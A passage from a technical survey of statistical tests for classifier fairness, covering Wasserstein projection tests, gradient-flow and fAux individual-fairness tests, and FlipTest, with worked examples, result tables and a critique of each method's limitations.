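Under the null hypothesis, gaps due to chance shrink in proportion to 1/√N. The number of flips then grows like √N while each flip covers a distance of order 1/√N, so the statistic stays at the same order of magnitude as N grows. The whole correction comes from a small number of people near the boundary, whereas the test for average scores slightly moves almost everyone with a positive label.

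Si and colleagues prove that the statistic for a single gap approaches a multiple of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. With equal groups and statistical parity, that multiple is N times the variance of the gap, divided by 8f. In the example, the multiple is 0.96/4 = 0.24, so the cutoff at the 0.05 level is 0.24 × 3.84 = 0.92, and the test does not reject. For equalized odds, the limit is again a weighted sum of two independent chi-squared variables.

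The density cancels when the auditor divides the statistic by its scale. The result is 0.4/0.24 = 1.67, which is exactly the square of the two-proportion z value of 1.29. The p-value is 0.20, but shuffling the ten group labels gives a p-value of 0.52, so neither approximation is suitable for a sample this small.

In practice, the cancellation is imperfect because the statistic uses the actual distances of the people who flip, while its scale uses an estimate of the density. Si and colleagues estimate the density with a kernel, which averages over people near the boundary and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The bandwidth, which sets how close counts as near, is N^(−1/5) in their experiments.

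Both groups of researchers tested their calibration on 2,000 simulated samples per sample size. In their simulations, one feature differed between the groups and the classifier used only the other, so it was fair by construction. These are the shares of samples in which each test wrongly rejected at the 0.05 level:

| Records in the sample | Test of average scores (Taskesen and colleagues) | Test of decisions (Si and colleagues) |
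|---|---|---|
| 30 | not reported | 22.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | not reported | 4.6% |

With 100 records, the test of average scores hardly ever rejects, which suggests that it would also miss many real disparities. With 30 records, the test of decisions wrongly flags more than a fifth of fair classifiers as unfair. Si and colleagues found that the statistic already followed the theoretical curve closely at that size, so the limit law is not the cause. They drew that curve from the known population, whereas the test has to estimate the scale from the sample. On average, only three of the 30 people are positive-label members of the smaller group, and only about five of the 30 lie within one bandwidth of the boundary.

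### Allowing a tolerance

Si and colleagues also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance ε. The auditor follows the same procedure but stops flipping once the gap is down to ε. In the example with five people per group and a tolerance of 0.2, only the man at 0.1 has to flip, so the projection distance is 0.01 and the statistic is 0.1.

The cutoff is set for the least favorable case, in which the true gap equals the tolerance ε. If a classifier's true gap is smaller, the test rejects less often than the significance level, which keeps Type I errors under control but reduces power. This one-sided version checks only whether men's approval rate exceeds women's by more than ε. To check both directions, an auditor can run the test once in each direction at half the significance level.

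Rejection is evidence that the disparity is larger than the tolerance, but failing to reject does not show that it is smaller. Del Barrio and colleagues designed their reversed test to show that the disparity is smaller than the tolerance.

### Rejection rates on real data

Si and colleagues applied the test of decisions to support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They compared an ordinary SVM with one that Donini and colleagues designed to satisfy fairness constraints during training. They split each dataset 1,000 times, training on 70% of the records and testing on the other 30%. The Arrhythmia data cover heart rhythm disorders, and the protected attribute is sex. In COMPAS, the groups are Black and white defendants. In the Drug data, which cover cannabis use, the groups are Black participants and everyone else.

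The table gives the percentage of splits in which each test rejected equal opportunity at the 0.05 level.

| Dataset | Ordinary SVM, projection | Ordinary SVM, Welch | Fairness-trained SVM, projection | Fairness-trained SVM, Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68.4 | 76.1 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| COMPAS | 100 | 100 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| Drug | 30.1 | 35.5 | 21.6 | 23.0 |

The two tests mostly agree, as the theory predicts for a single gap. Their results are closest on COMPAS, which has the largest test sets (about 1,580 records), and furthest apart on Arrhythmia, which has the smallest (about 136). Welch's test rejects more often in four of the six comparisons. Nobody knows which classifiers were truly fair, so the extra rejections could reflect more power or more false alarms.

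Welch's test does not apply directly to equalized odds. The projection test rejected equalized odds for the ordinary SVM in 75.1%, 100% and 30.5% of splits, in the order of the table, and for the fairness-trained SVM in 13.7%, 21.7% and 17.2%.

Fairness training clearly helped on Arrhythmia and COMPAS. The Drug result is weaker. The test is also less reliable there, because only 33 of the 1,885 participants are Black and an average test set contains about ten of them. Even after fairness training, every rejection rate is at least twice the 5% expected from a perfectly fair classifier and a well-calibrated test. Like other results from repeated splits, these rates describe a training method rather than one fixed classifier. They also depend on sample size, so a higher rate on one dataset does not by itself mean a larger disparity.

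### Regularization and the two criteria

Taskesen and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on COMPAS with a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Their test rejected the classifier over a wide range of penalties and passed it only when the penalty was large, which reduced accuracy. Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with the test of decisions and a different selection of COMPAS records. The statistic fell only slightly, and the test still rejected the classifier when the penalty was strong.

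They explain the contrast by supposing that a strong penalty multiplies every coefficient by the same small number. With a multiplier of 0.01, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.505 and 0.497. The average scores of any two groups are then almost equal, which is nearly what probabilistic fairness requires. But every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, so the gap in approval rates doesn't change.

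This explains the small gap in average scores but not the change in the test result. Shrinking all coefficients by the same factor also reduces the spread of the scores, and therefore the standard error of the gap. The features still have to move about as far to equalize the flatter scores. Once scores are close to 0.5, further shrinkage of this kind barely changes the p-value. A more likely reason for the pass is that a real ridge penalty shrinks some coefficients more than others, which changes how the classifier ranks people.

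The two criteria can disagree even without regularization. Suppose every qualified man scores 0.55, while half of the qualified women score 0.3 and half score 0.8. Both groups average 0.55, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of the men and only half of the women. Taskesen and colleagues warn that a classifier can satisfy the probabilistic criterion but not the original one, or the reverse.

### Extension to regression

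Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, apply the same method to models that predict a number, such as a grade or a price. They test whether average predictions, or average errors, are equal across groups. For a linear model with coefficient vector ρ and equal average predictions as the criterion, the squared projection distance has a closed form. Written in terms of the gap g and the groups' shares of the sample, w and 1 − w, it is

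w(1 − w) · g² / ‖ρ‖²

Dividing N times this by the correct scale gives exactly the square of Welch's t, if the auditor estimates each group's variance around its own mean. The published shortcut for the scale of a linear model uses squared predictions instead of squared deviations from the mean. If predicted grades average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the shortcut would make the scale 37 times too large, and the test would almost never reject.

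A correctly calibrated test at the 0.05 level should pass about 95% of fair models. A test that passes more is conservative, which usually reduces its power. In simulations by Li and colleagues, their projection test passed fair models more often than a permutation test did, which they count as an advantage, but the permutation test had slightly more power for small samples and small effects. An inflated scale would produce this pattern. The projection test was much faster, taking 2.7 seconds per experiment compared with 36 for the permutation test.

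They also tested predictions of Portuguese students' final grades in Portuguese and mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model predicted grades 0.38 points higher for girls in Portuguese (p = 0.02) and 0.09 points lower for girls in mathematics (p = 0.71). A lasso model, which can set coefficients to zero, predicted Portuguese grades only 0.07 points lower for girls, but the p-value was 0.01. This is possible if the lasso model's predictions vary very little.

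### What the feature metric changes

Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute differences does not change the decision of Taskesen and colleagues' test, although they give this replacement as an example of how the outcome can depend on the way the auditor measures distance between records. The shortest distance a record must move to change β·x by a given amount is the same for every record, and a new norm multiplies that distance by a constant. The statistic and its cutoff are both multiplied by the square of the constant, so the test rejects in the same cases.

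In the test of decisions with a linear classifier, changing the norm rescales every distance to the boundary by the same factor, so the order of the flips stays the same. The result can still change if the auditor keeps the bandwidth of the density estimate fixed. Scaling the bandwidth with the spread of the distances prevents this.

When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of metric can change who is nearest to it and therefore whose classification flips. In a large sample, this choice matters little for a single gap because the density cancels, but it can change the balance between the two parts of equalized odds. Auditors can also penalize movement differently depending on a person's group, and Si and colleagues cite work by Hui and others that gained statistical power by tuning this penalty. Taskesen and colleagues recommend prohibiting anyone from tuning the metric to obtain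 a favorable result.

The metric matters much more for the explanation that accompanies the test. Both teams present the altered sample as a way to see what makes a classifier unfair. Li and colleagues use it on Boston housing data, comparing predicted prices in areas with high and low air pollution. After equalizing the averages, they rank the features by how much each one's movement contributed. The percentage of lower-status residents comes first, followed by distance to employment centers, closeness to the Charles River and access to highways. They interpret these features as the drivers of the model's unfairness.

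That interpretation does not follow from the method. In a linear model, the smallest repair moves everyone in a group by the same multiple of ρ, so feature j contributes in proportion to its squared coefficient, whether or not it differs between the groups. The ranking also depends on units. If an auditor measured the property tax rate in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its coefficient would be 1,000 times larger and its contribution a million times larger relative to the other features. Standardizing the features would remove the dependence on units, but a feature identically distributed in both groups could still rank first.

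### Categorical features and curved boundaries

Much tabular data is categorical, and an ordinary norm allows meaningless moves, such as changing a person from "not married" to 0.3 "married". Si and colleagues rule these out with a cost that is a fixed amount δ for a move between two permitted categories and infinite for a move to any other value. The cost for continuous features is unchanged.

They prove that, for a linear classifier, the density condition behind the limit law still holds if the continuous features have a positive density within every combination of categories and at least one of them has a nonzero coefficient. In large samples, only people very close to the boundary flip. Anyone closer than δ crosses by changing only continuous features, so the choice of δ no longer matters.

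If every feature is categorical, the distances take only a limited number of values, so no smooth density exists at the boundary and the theorem does not apply. The Adult dataset falls in between, since it records age and weekly hours as whole numbers and many people work exactly 40 hours. A permutation test does not require a smooth density.

Si and colleagues call their method a black-box test because the algorithm needs only each person's decision and distance to the boundary. However, computing the distance requires knowledge of the boundary. The distance is easy to compute for a linear classifier but much harder for XGBoost or a neural network, where the auditor would have to search for the nearest record with a different decision.

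The formula for kernel classifiers, which can have curved boundaries, gives a squared distance. An auditor should take the square root before applying the limit law, which requires a finite density at zero. Squaring concentrates the values so much near zero that their density there becomes infinite.

### Adding a minimum utility

A lender may need to know whether a policy is both fair and profitable. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests these conditions together. The null hypothesis is that the expected utility, such as profit or a health benefit, is at least r, and that a measure of group difference in the probability of receiving a treatment is at most ε. The auditor measures how much people's features would have to change for both conditions to hold.

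Rejection may therefore mean that the policy is unfair, that its utility is too low, or that no realistic population would satisfy both conditions at once. An auditor who needs to know which condition failed also has to test each one separately.

The measure of group difference also departs from statistical parity. Let π₁(x) and π₀(x) be the probabilities that the policy treats a person with features x in group 1 and group 0, respectively. Chen and colleagues compare the distributions of π₁(X) and π₀(X), drawing X from the same population for both. A policy that ignores the protected attribute has π₁ = π₀, so it meets the fairness condition. The rule that approves everyone who works more than 50 hours a week would pass, although it approves 20% of men and 10% of women. In effect, the test checks for direct use of the attribute and misses disparities that arise through other features.

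Their formula for the projection distance is stricter than their definition of it. The formula averages |π₁(x) − π₀(x)| over individuals, which can give a positive value even when the two overall distributions are the same. The formula and the definition agree if the same group has the higher probability at every x.

To estimate utility, the auditor also has to predict what would have happened to each person under the other decision. Chen and colleagues assume unconfoundedness, meaning that among people with the same features and group, the decision is unrelated to how well each person would do under either decision. This assumption can fail if loan officers use information that the dataset lacks.

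In a simulated pricing problem, the only feature is a click rate between 0 and 1, and the policies differ in how strongly they favor young buyers over older ones. Every policy Chen and colleagues tried has a true group difference of at least 0.05 by their measure. All the policies are therefore unfair at tolerances of 0.01 to 0.04, but the test rejected only those that favored young buyers more strongly. The test lacks power partly by design, because its cutoff comes from an upper bound on the limiting distribution.

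They also raised the required utility from 1.2 to 2.8 and saw the statistic increase. But with these policies, the expected utility cannot exceed 1.9 if click rates are at most 100%. For requirements of 2.0 and above, no permissible population satisfies the null hypothesis, so the distance can be finite only if the calculation gives some buyers click rates above 100%.

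## Tests that use the model's gradients

In a projection test, the auditor moves many records until the gap between two groups closes. A gradient is more local. It describes how the score for one record responds to small changes in its features. For d features, it is the list of partial derivatives of the score h:

∇h(x) = (∂h/∂x₁, …, ∂h/∂x_d)

If a record x changes by a small vector Δ, its score h(x) changes by about ∇h(x)·Δ, the sum of each derivative times the change in its feature. For a logistic classifier with coefficients β, the gradient is h(1 − h)β. With β = (1, 2) and a score of 0.5, the gradient is (0.25, 0.5), so raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.025.

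### Following the direction of a proxy

When the developer has removed sex from the inputs, the auditor cannot take a derivative with respect to sex. The auditor can instead pick a direction in the remaining features that is correlated with sex and calculate how much the score changes in that direction. A large change suggests that the classifier relies on features that stand in for sex.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tests whether any single value of a feature reveals group membership. In the Adult dataset, the test flags "husband" and "wife", as expected, but it also finds rare values that averages over a whole feature can miss. For native country, "United States" has more mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander race than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" does, although each of those three reveals far more about the race of the people who have it.

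Sharma checks one feature at a time and warns that several features can each reveal little about a group but identify it together. A gradient covers all features at once, but the auditor needs to know which direction to follow. The two main gradient methods get that direction from a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. Both methods target individual fairness rather than gaps between groups.

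### Searching for similar records with a higher loss

The five-step test in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) starts from a person in the audit sample and searches for a similar record on which the classifier does much worse.

1. Learn a fair metric, which defines who counts as similar. The auditor fits one logistic regression that predicts sex and another that predicts race. Their two coefficient vectors span a "sensitive subspace", and the squared distance d²(x, x′) ignores any difference between x and x′ that lies within it. Two records that differ only in this way have distance 0.
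2. Run a gradient flow from each audit record x₀ with label y. The record moves in small steps in the direction that most increases ℓ(h(x), y) − λd²(x, x₀), where ℓ is the classifier's loss and λ sets the penalty for moving away from x₀. Movement within the sensitive subspace costs nothing.
3. Divide the loss at the end of the flow by the loss at the start. This gives a ratio rᵢ for each person.
4. Compute the average ratio S and its standard deviation V over the n people, and from them a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, T_n = S − 1.645 · V/√n.
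5. Reject the null hypothesis if T_n is above a tolerance δ.

The null hypothesis is that the average ratio in the population is at most δ. Maity and colleagues set δ = 1.25 by taking the reciprocal of the four-fifths rule's threshold. The test uses the central limit theorem for calibration, since S is an average of independent ratios if the auditor fixes the model and the metric beforehand.

The effect size is S. T_n is a confidence bound, so it depends on the sample size. If the average ratio is 1.30 and the standard deviation is 2, T_n is 1.265 with 9,000 people and the test rejects, but with 900 people T_n is 1.19 and the test does not reject.

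The loss is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. For example, a person with a positive label and a score of 0.8 has a loss of 0.223. Suppose the classifier is logistic and has a coefficient of 1 along a direction in which movement is free. After 100 steps of size 0.01 in that direction, the score falls to 0.76 and the ratio of the new loss to the original is 1.21. After 400 steps, the score is 0.55 and the ratio is 2.71.

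The null hypothesis depends on the number of steps, so the same classifier can satisfy it at 100 steps and violate it at 400. Maity and colleagues correctly state that the test controls Type I errors for any stopping time, but they recommend a long flow because a short one may miss the records that show a classifier is unfair.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Maity and colleagues split the 45,222 complete Adult records ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for the audit. They left sex and race out of the inputs but kept marital status and family relationship. They tested four classifiers:

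- an ordinary neural network, as the baseline
- Project, the same kind of network trained after removing the sensitive subspace from the data
- Reductions, a method by Agarwal and others that constrains group differences during training, here with equalized odds as the criterion
- SenSR, a method by Yurochkin and others that trains for individual fairness

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people with positive labels and the accuracy on people with negative labels. The average odds difference is the average of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between two groups. The flow had 500 steps of size 0.01.

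| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Average odds difference, sex | Average odds difference, race | T_n | Splits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.817 | −0.151 | −0.061 | 3.676 | 10 of 10 |
| Project | 0.825 | −0.147 | −0.053 | 1.660 | 9 of 10 |
| Reductions | 0.800 | 0.001 | −0.027 | 5.712 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 0.765 | −0.074 | −0.048 | 1.021 | 0 of 10 |

Reductions almost eliminated the average odds difference between the sexes, but its T_n was worse than the baseline's. T_n varied a lot between splits, with standard deviations of 2.2 for the baseline and 2.3 for Reductions, so on its own this comparison is not decisive. A second version of the test gives firmer support. It divides the error rate after the flow by the error rate before it, and its lower bound was 2.262 for the baseline and 3.275 for Reductions, with standard deviations near 0.35. (Project scored 1.800 on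 this version, with 8 rejections, and SenSR 1.081, with none.)

Maity and colleagues conjecture that group-fairness methods may balance outcomes by treating similar people from different groups differently. Even when sex is not an input, a network can equalize error rates by raising the scores of records that look like women's, such as those with the value "wife". This narrows the gap between the groups but makes each score depend more on markers of sex, and the gradient flow exploits that dependence.

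A test of equalized odds compares the classifier's error rates for men and women, while the gradient-flow test compares each person with an altered version of the same person. An auditor therefore can't use a pass on one test as evidence about the other.

The mismatch is reversed on COMPAS, where SenSR passed the individual test in all ten splits, with a T_n of 1.098, but its average odds difference for race was 0.237, barely below the baseline's 0.260. Reductions cut that difference to 0.037 but failed the individual test in every split. Its T_n of 1.763 was still better than the baseline's 2.385, so training for group fairness does not always worsen the result of the individual test.

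On Adult, the average odds difference of 0.001 for Reductions is weaker evidence of equalized odds than a joint test would be, because the measure adds signed gaps. A true positive rate 0.05 higher for women and a false positive rate 0.05 lower would cancel. SenSR's success is less surprising than it looks, because it is trained to resist the same kind of attack that the auditor runs, with a metric built in the same way. SenSR also had the lowest balanced accuracy.

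### Problems with the loss ratio

Maity and colleagues describe 1.25 as the largest permissible increase in loss for an individual, but the test applies this limit to the average over individuals. If 95% of people have a loss ratio of 1 and 5% have a loss ratio of 5, the average is 1.20 and the classifier satisfies the null hypothesis.

The ratio can also give more weight to a score change that leaves the decision the same than to one that reverses it. If the flow lowers a qualified applicant's score from 0.99 to 0.95, the loss becomes 5.1 times as large, although a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would approve the applicant at either score. If it lowers another qualified applicant's score from 0.55 to 0.45, the lender would refuse the applicant, but the ratio is only 1.34. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that small losses inflate the variance and reduce the test's power. The version based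 on error rates avoids this problem because it counts only changes between correct and incorrect decisions.

A developer could pass either version of the test by rescaling the classifier's scores, without changing any decisions. In the earlier example, a person with a score of 0.8 had a ratio of 2.71 after 400 steps. If the developer multiplies the classifier's log-odds by 0.1, every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but the person's score becomes 0.53, the gradient shrinks, and the same 400 steps give a ratio of about 1.01. Smaller gradients also move fewer records across the threshold, so the error-rate ratio falls too.

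### fAux: comparing the gradients of two models

In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) test individual fairness without the metric or the search. They treat a record as the product of influences that are unrelated to the protected attribute A and influences that depend on it. They define a classifier as individually fair if its output stays the same when only the influences that depend on A change. They therefore require the derivative of the score with respect to A to be small at each record, a condition they call the local independence criterion.

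By the chain rule, that derivative is the gradient of the score times the rate at which the features change with A. The second factor is unknown, because nobody has an exact model of how sex influences occupation or working hours. Castiglione and colleagues approximate it by working backwards. They train an auxiliary model a(x) that predicts A from the features, then find the smallest change in the features that raises its prediction by a given amount. For one binary attribute the result is

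fAux score = |∇h · ∇a| / ‖∇a‖²

Suppose ∇h = (0.10, 0.20) and ∇a = (0.40, 0) for some record. The fAux score is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, so the smallest change in the features that raises the predicted probability of being male by 0.10 changes the classifier's score by 0.025. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the fAux score is zero.

The formula gives inflated scores where the auxiliary model's predictions are close to 0 or 1. For a logistic auxiliary model, ∇a is proportional to a(1 − a). At a prediction of 0.999, which would not be unusual for someone recorded as "husband", the gradient is 250 times smaller than at 0.5. After dividing by its square, the score is 250 times larger for the same classifier gradient.

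A normalized variant scales both gradients to length 1, so the score becomes the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.45 in the example. This removes the instability, and the score no longer changes if the developer multiplies the classifier's log-odds by a constant. But it also discards the gradients' lengths, so a classifier that hardly responds to anything near a given record still gets 0.45 if its gradient points the same way. Another variant replaces the raw gradients with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference record to the person's own record.

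### FlipTest, a method without gradients

Castiglione and colleagues compare fAux with the gradient flow and with a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses optimal transport to match each woman in the data to a man. The matching minimizes the total transport cost while keeping the distribution of matched men the same as that of men in general. *FlipTest* then compares the classifier's decisions within each pair. The negative flipset contains the women the classifier rejects although it accepts their male counterparts, and the positive flipset contains the accepted women whose counterparts it rejects.

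With an exact matching, the two sets are the same size only if the classifier satisfies statistical parity. In the invented table of 3,000 people, the classifier approves 100 of the 1,000 women, and an exact matching would give them 200 approved counterparts, so the negative flipset must have 100 more members than the positive one. The negative set could contain 100 women and the positive set none, or they could contain 180 and 80. A test of approval rates cannot distinguish these cases, although 260 women have a different outcome from their counterparts in the second case, compared with 100 in the first.

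If the two flipsets are the same size, the classifier satisfies statistical parity in the sample, but large flipsets can still point to discrimination within a group, which the overall rates can hide. Black and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic hiring data that record only hair length and work experience. The women in the positive flipset had much longer hair than those in the negative one, which suggested that the classifier disadvantaged women with short hair.

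Exact matching becomes slow for large samples and does not extend to new people, so Black and colleagues approximate it with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces male counterparts and another is trained to distinguish them from real men. The result depends on how well the networks are trained and on the cost function, for which they chose the square of the summed feature differences. They present a flipset as a starting point for investigation. A flipset has no null distribution, and membership in one does not prove that sex caused the decision.

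### How well fAux finds discrimination

To measure their test's accuracy, Castiglione and colleagues needed data in which they knew who had suffered discrimination. They joined pairs of real datasets, using the label from one as the label and the label from the other as the protected attribute. A bias level between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the label and the protected attribute were associated. They combined the two sets of features either by placing them side by side or by multiplying them together, and multiplying hides the protected information much better. Because they generated the records from a known model, they could also generate each record's counterpart with a different protected attribute and compare the classifier's two scores.

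Each method ranks records by how unfair the classifier seems to be on each one. Average precision summarizes the ranking. It is 1 if every true case ranks above all other records, and about equal to the share of records that are true cases if the ranking is random.

| Data for A / for the label | Bias level | Features | fAux | fAux, normalized | Gradient flow | FlipTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
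| Magic / backache | 0.5 | Multiplied | 0.332 | 0.876 | 0.407 | 0.598 |
| Magic / backache | 0.5 | Side by side | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.400 | 0.880 |
| Magic / backache | 1 | Multiplied | 0.311 | 0.978 | 0.576 | 0.433 |
| Magic / backache | 1 | Side by side | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| Australian / credit | 0.5 | Multiplied | 0.615 | 0.815 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| Australian / credit | 0.5 | Side by side | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.653 | 0.678 |
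| Australian / credit | 1 | Multiplied | 0.564 | 0.910 | 0.687 | 0.701 |
| Australian / credit | 1 | Side by side | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.732 |

The normalized variant has the highest value in every row of this table, from 0.815 to 1.000, compared with 0.400 to 0.820 for the gradient flow. The plain variant does well only when the features lie side by side. With multiplied features, it is worse than the gradient flow in three of four cases. FlipTest's results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.285.

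These results concern the ranking of individual records, but Maity and colleagues designed their test to decide, with a known error rate, whether a whole classifier exceeds a tolerance. Average precision does not measure how well the test does this. Castiglione and colleagues also discarded every categorical feature when they built the synthetic data, whereas most columns in Adult are categorical.

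Real datasets don't show which individuals a classifier has treated unfairly, so Castiglione and colleagues trained two networks on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and two on bank marketing data, with age divided at 25. One network in each pair had an adversarial penalty meant to remove information about the protected attribute. The normalized fAux scores were higher for the network without the penalty, and they separated the two networks more clearly than the other methods' scores did. The comparison assumes that the penalty worked, and it consists of plotted distributions without a statistical test.

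They also checked whether each method ranks features in the order of their mutual information with A. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the integrated-gradient variant scored 0.896 on Adult and 0.814 on the bank data, compared with 0.810 and 0.752 for FlipTest. But the fAux ranking uses only the auxiliary model's gradients, so it would be the same for a fair classifier and an unfair one. It identifies proxies in the data whether or not the classifier uses them.

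In a wider set of synthetic experiments, fAux worked well at bias levels of 0.75 and above but was less reliable at 0.5 and below, and at 0.25 or less it was sometimes no better than guessing. It also did worse when the auxiliary model predicted A poorly or when the classifier had extremely steep gradients. A low fAux score is therefore weak evidence of fairness, particularly where any discrimination would be slight.

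### Scores without a calibrated cutoff

Castiglione and colleagues leave the cutoff for the fAux score to regulators or to experience from manual audits. No theorem connects a cutoff to a Type I error rate. A fixed cutoff also means different things in different datasets, because the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.32 with 10 features and 0.10 with 100. A normalized score of 0.3 would be unremarkable with 10 features but striking with 100. Encoding a categorical feature as many columns alone changes d.

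A permutation test that shuffles the protected attribute A and retrains the auxiliary model gives the scores to expect when the features carry no information about A. That hypothesis is false for almost any real dataset, including those on which the classifier is fair, so rejecting it does not show that the classifier is unfair.

Other tools use gradients only to guide a search for discriminatory cases, as DICE does with its entropy measure. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) compares six test generators by the share of their test cases that are discriminatory. In one setting on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the share was 28% to 34% for ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair, which follow gradients, and 22% to 26% for the other three. A better search raises these percentages even if the classifier stays the same, so, like the DICE figures, they do not estimate the rate of discrimination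 among real applicants.

### Comparing gradients between groups

An auditor who knows A could also compare the average gradients for men and women. The null hypothesis of equal averages would be easy to test, but it does not correspond to any of the usual fairness criteria. Suppose a logistic classifier gives every man a score of 0.2 and every woman 0.8. The gradients are identical because h(1 − h) is 0.16 for both scores, yet any threshold between the two scores puts all the men in one class and all the women in the other.

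Recent work compares gradients of the loss, which also depend on the true label. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network (such as users of a social media site) partly from their connections. They generated seven synthetic graphs with increasing bias and trained a classifier on each. Among misclassified training nodes, the difference between the groups' average gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap in positive decisions. A single parameter controlled the bias in all seven graphs, so any quantity that grows with it would show a high correlation.

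Results on the real graphs were less consistent. The gradients of the two groups hardly overlapped in the German credit data but overlapped completely in Pokec-z, a sample of users from a Slovak social network. Yet an ordinary graph network trained on Pokec-z had a gap of 8.2 percentage points in positive decisions between users from different regions, which an auditor relying on the gradients would have missed.

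When A is unknown, Zhu and colleagues propose GradDist, which estimates the density of the gradients among misclassified nodes and divides the distance between its two highest peaks by the range of the data. Its correlations with the bias parameter were 0.87 to 0.90 on three families of synthetic graphs. But the peaks may not correspond to protected groups. With log loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is h − Y, which at a threshold of 0.5 is above 0.5 for a mistaken approval and below −0.5 for a mistaken refusal. A classifier that makes both kinds of mistake equally often in every group would therefore still produce two peaks. GradDist also has no null hypothesis and does not control Type I errors.

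The idea of using gradients came from tabular data. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* that gradients from a network's last layer reveal more about a person's group than the input features do. Each gradient is the network's internal vector for a person multiplied by the network's prediction error for that person. Because the error depends on the true label, the gradients can contain more information than the features alone, but never more than the features and the label together.

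Luo and colleagues use the gradients to reweight training records, not to test a classifier. Their method reduced a summed measure of equalized-odds violations on COMPAS from 42.1% to 29.1%. Without the gradients, the rest of the method reduced it to 29.5%, and this 0.4-point difference is well within the variation between runs. There is still little evidence that group-wise gradients are useful for auditing tabular classifiers.

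### Model access, trees and categories

Maity and colleagues say that their test best suits internal investigators because it requires the model's parameters or gradients. An outside auditor can estimate the gradient of a smooth classifier by changing one feature at a time and querying the score. With 40 columns, each step takes 41 queries, so running 500 steps on each of the 9,044 records in an Adult audit sample takes about 185 million queries.

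Decision trees are a harder problem because their score is constant within each region defined by the splits and jumps at the boundaries, so its derivative with respect to the features is zero almost everywhere. Ferrara cites work from 2021 and 2022 in which gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, gave the best results on tabular data. (The "gradient" in the name refers to how the algorithm fits the trees.) In the gradient-flow test, no record would move and every loss ratio would be 1, so any tree model would pass, even one that splits directly on "wife". The plain fAux score would also be zero, and the normalized score would be undefined.

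An auditor could train a smooth model to imitate a tree-based classifier and test the smooth model, but the result would apply only to the imitation. FlipTest uses only the classifier's decisions, so it works with trees.

Categorical features are a problem even for neural networks. A gradient flow can make the same meaningless moves between categories that Si and colleagues ruled out in their projection test. The network still returns a score for the altered record, but no such record appeared in its training data. Castiglione and colleagues raise this objection against search methods in general. Their own method takes derivatives only at real records, but those derivatives still measure the effect of a small change that a categorical feature cannot make.

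### When the chosen direction is wrong

Both methods depend on the model that predicts A. In a simulation with two features, Maity and colleagues examined this dependence. Similar people could differ in the first feature but not in the second, so a fair logistic classifier has a coefficient of 0 on the first. With the correct metric, the test accepted classifiers whose first coefficient was between about -1.5 and 1.5, whatever the second coefficient was.

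They then rotated the free direction by 5 and 10 degrees. The test still accepted classifiers that ignored the first feature, but it began to reject others with a large second coefficient. The geometry explains why. At 10 degrees, one unit of free movement changes the first feature by 0.98 and the second by 0.17. A classifier with coefficients 1 and 4 then has an effective coefficient of 0.98 + 0.69 = 1.68 along the free direction, which is above the limit. (The printed formula for the rotated metric omits the cross term that a rotation requires.)

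Maity and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an error in the metric can change the loss ratio. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the flow, so a long flow gives the test power but also makes it more sensitive to errors in the metric. Their theory guarantees a negligible effect only if the error shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of audit records. The error of a metric learned from m records usually shrinks only like 1/√m, so m would have to be much larger than n². With 9,044 audit records, n² is more than 80 million. This condition describes the worst case, but Project's results on Adult suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. Project's network ignored the sensitive subspace learned from the training data, yet the test rejected the network in nine of ten splits, probably because the auditor's subspace, learned from the test data, was slightly different.

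An auditor can instead define similarity by the learned metric. The Type I guarantee then holds for that definition if the metric is learned from separate data, but in the Adult experiment it was learned from the audit records.

The direction would be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose that age has the same distribution among men and women, that women have on average one standard deviation fewer years in their current job, and that age and job tenure have a correlation of 0.8 within each sex. Only tenure differs between the sexes, but a logistic regression that predicts sex will also use age, because a short tenure is stronger evidence that someone is a woman if that person is older. Assuming normal distributions, the regression's coefficients for being male, in standard units, have a ratio of 1 for tenure to −0.8 for age.

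In this example, a classifier that scores people by age alone gives men and women the same distribution of scores, and changing a woman's tenure to match a man's would not affect her score. Yet its normalized fAux score is 0.62. The gradient-flow test may also reject, because a record can move freely along a direction that includes age, which raises the loss. The coefficients of a model that predicts sex show which features help to predict it, not how a person's record would differ if that person were of the other sex.

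## Tests that use the model's internal representations

An auditor with access to a model's internal values can also compare its representations between groups. These are the intermediate vectors the model uses to compute the score.

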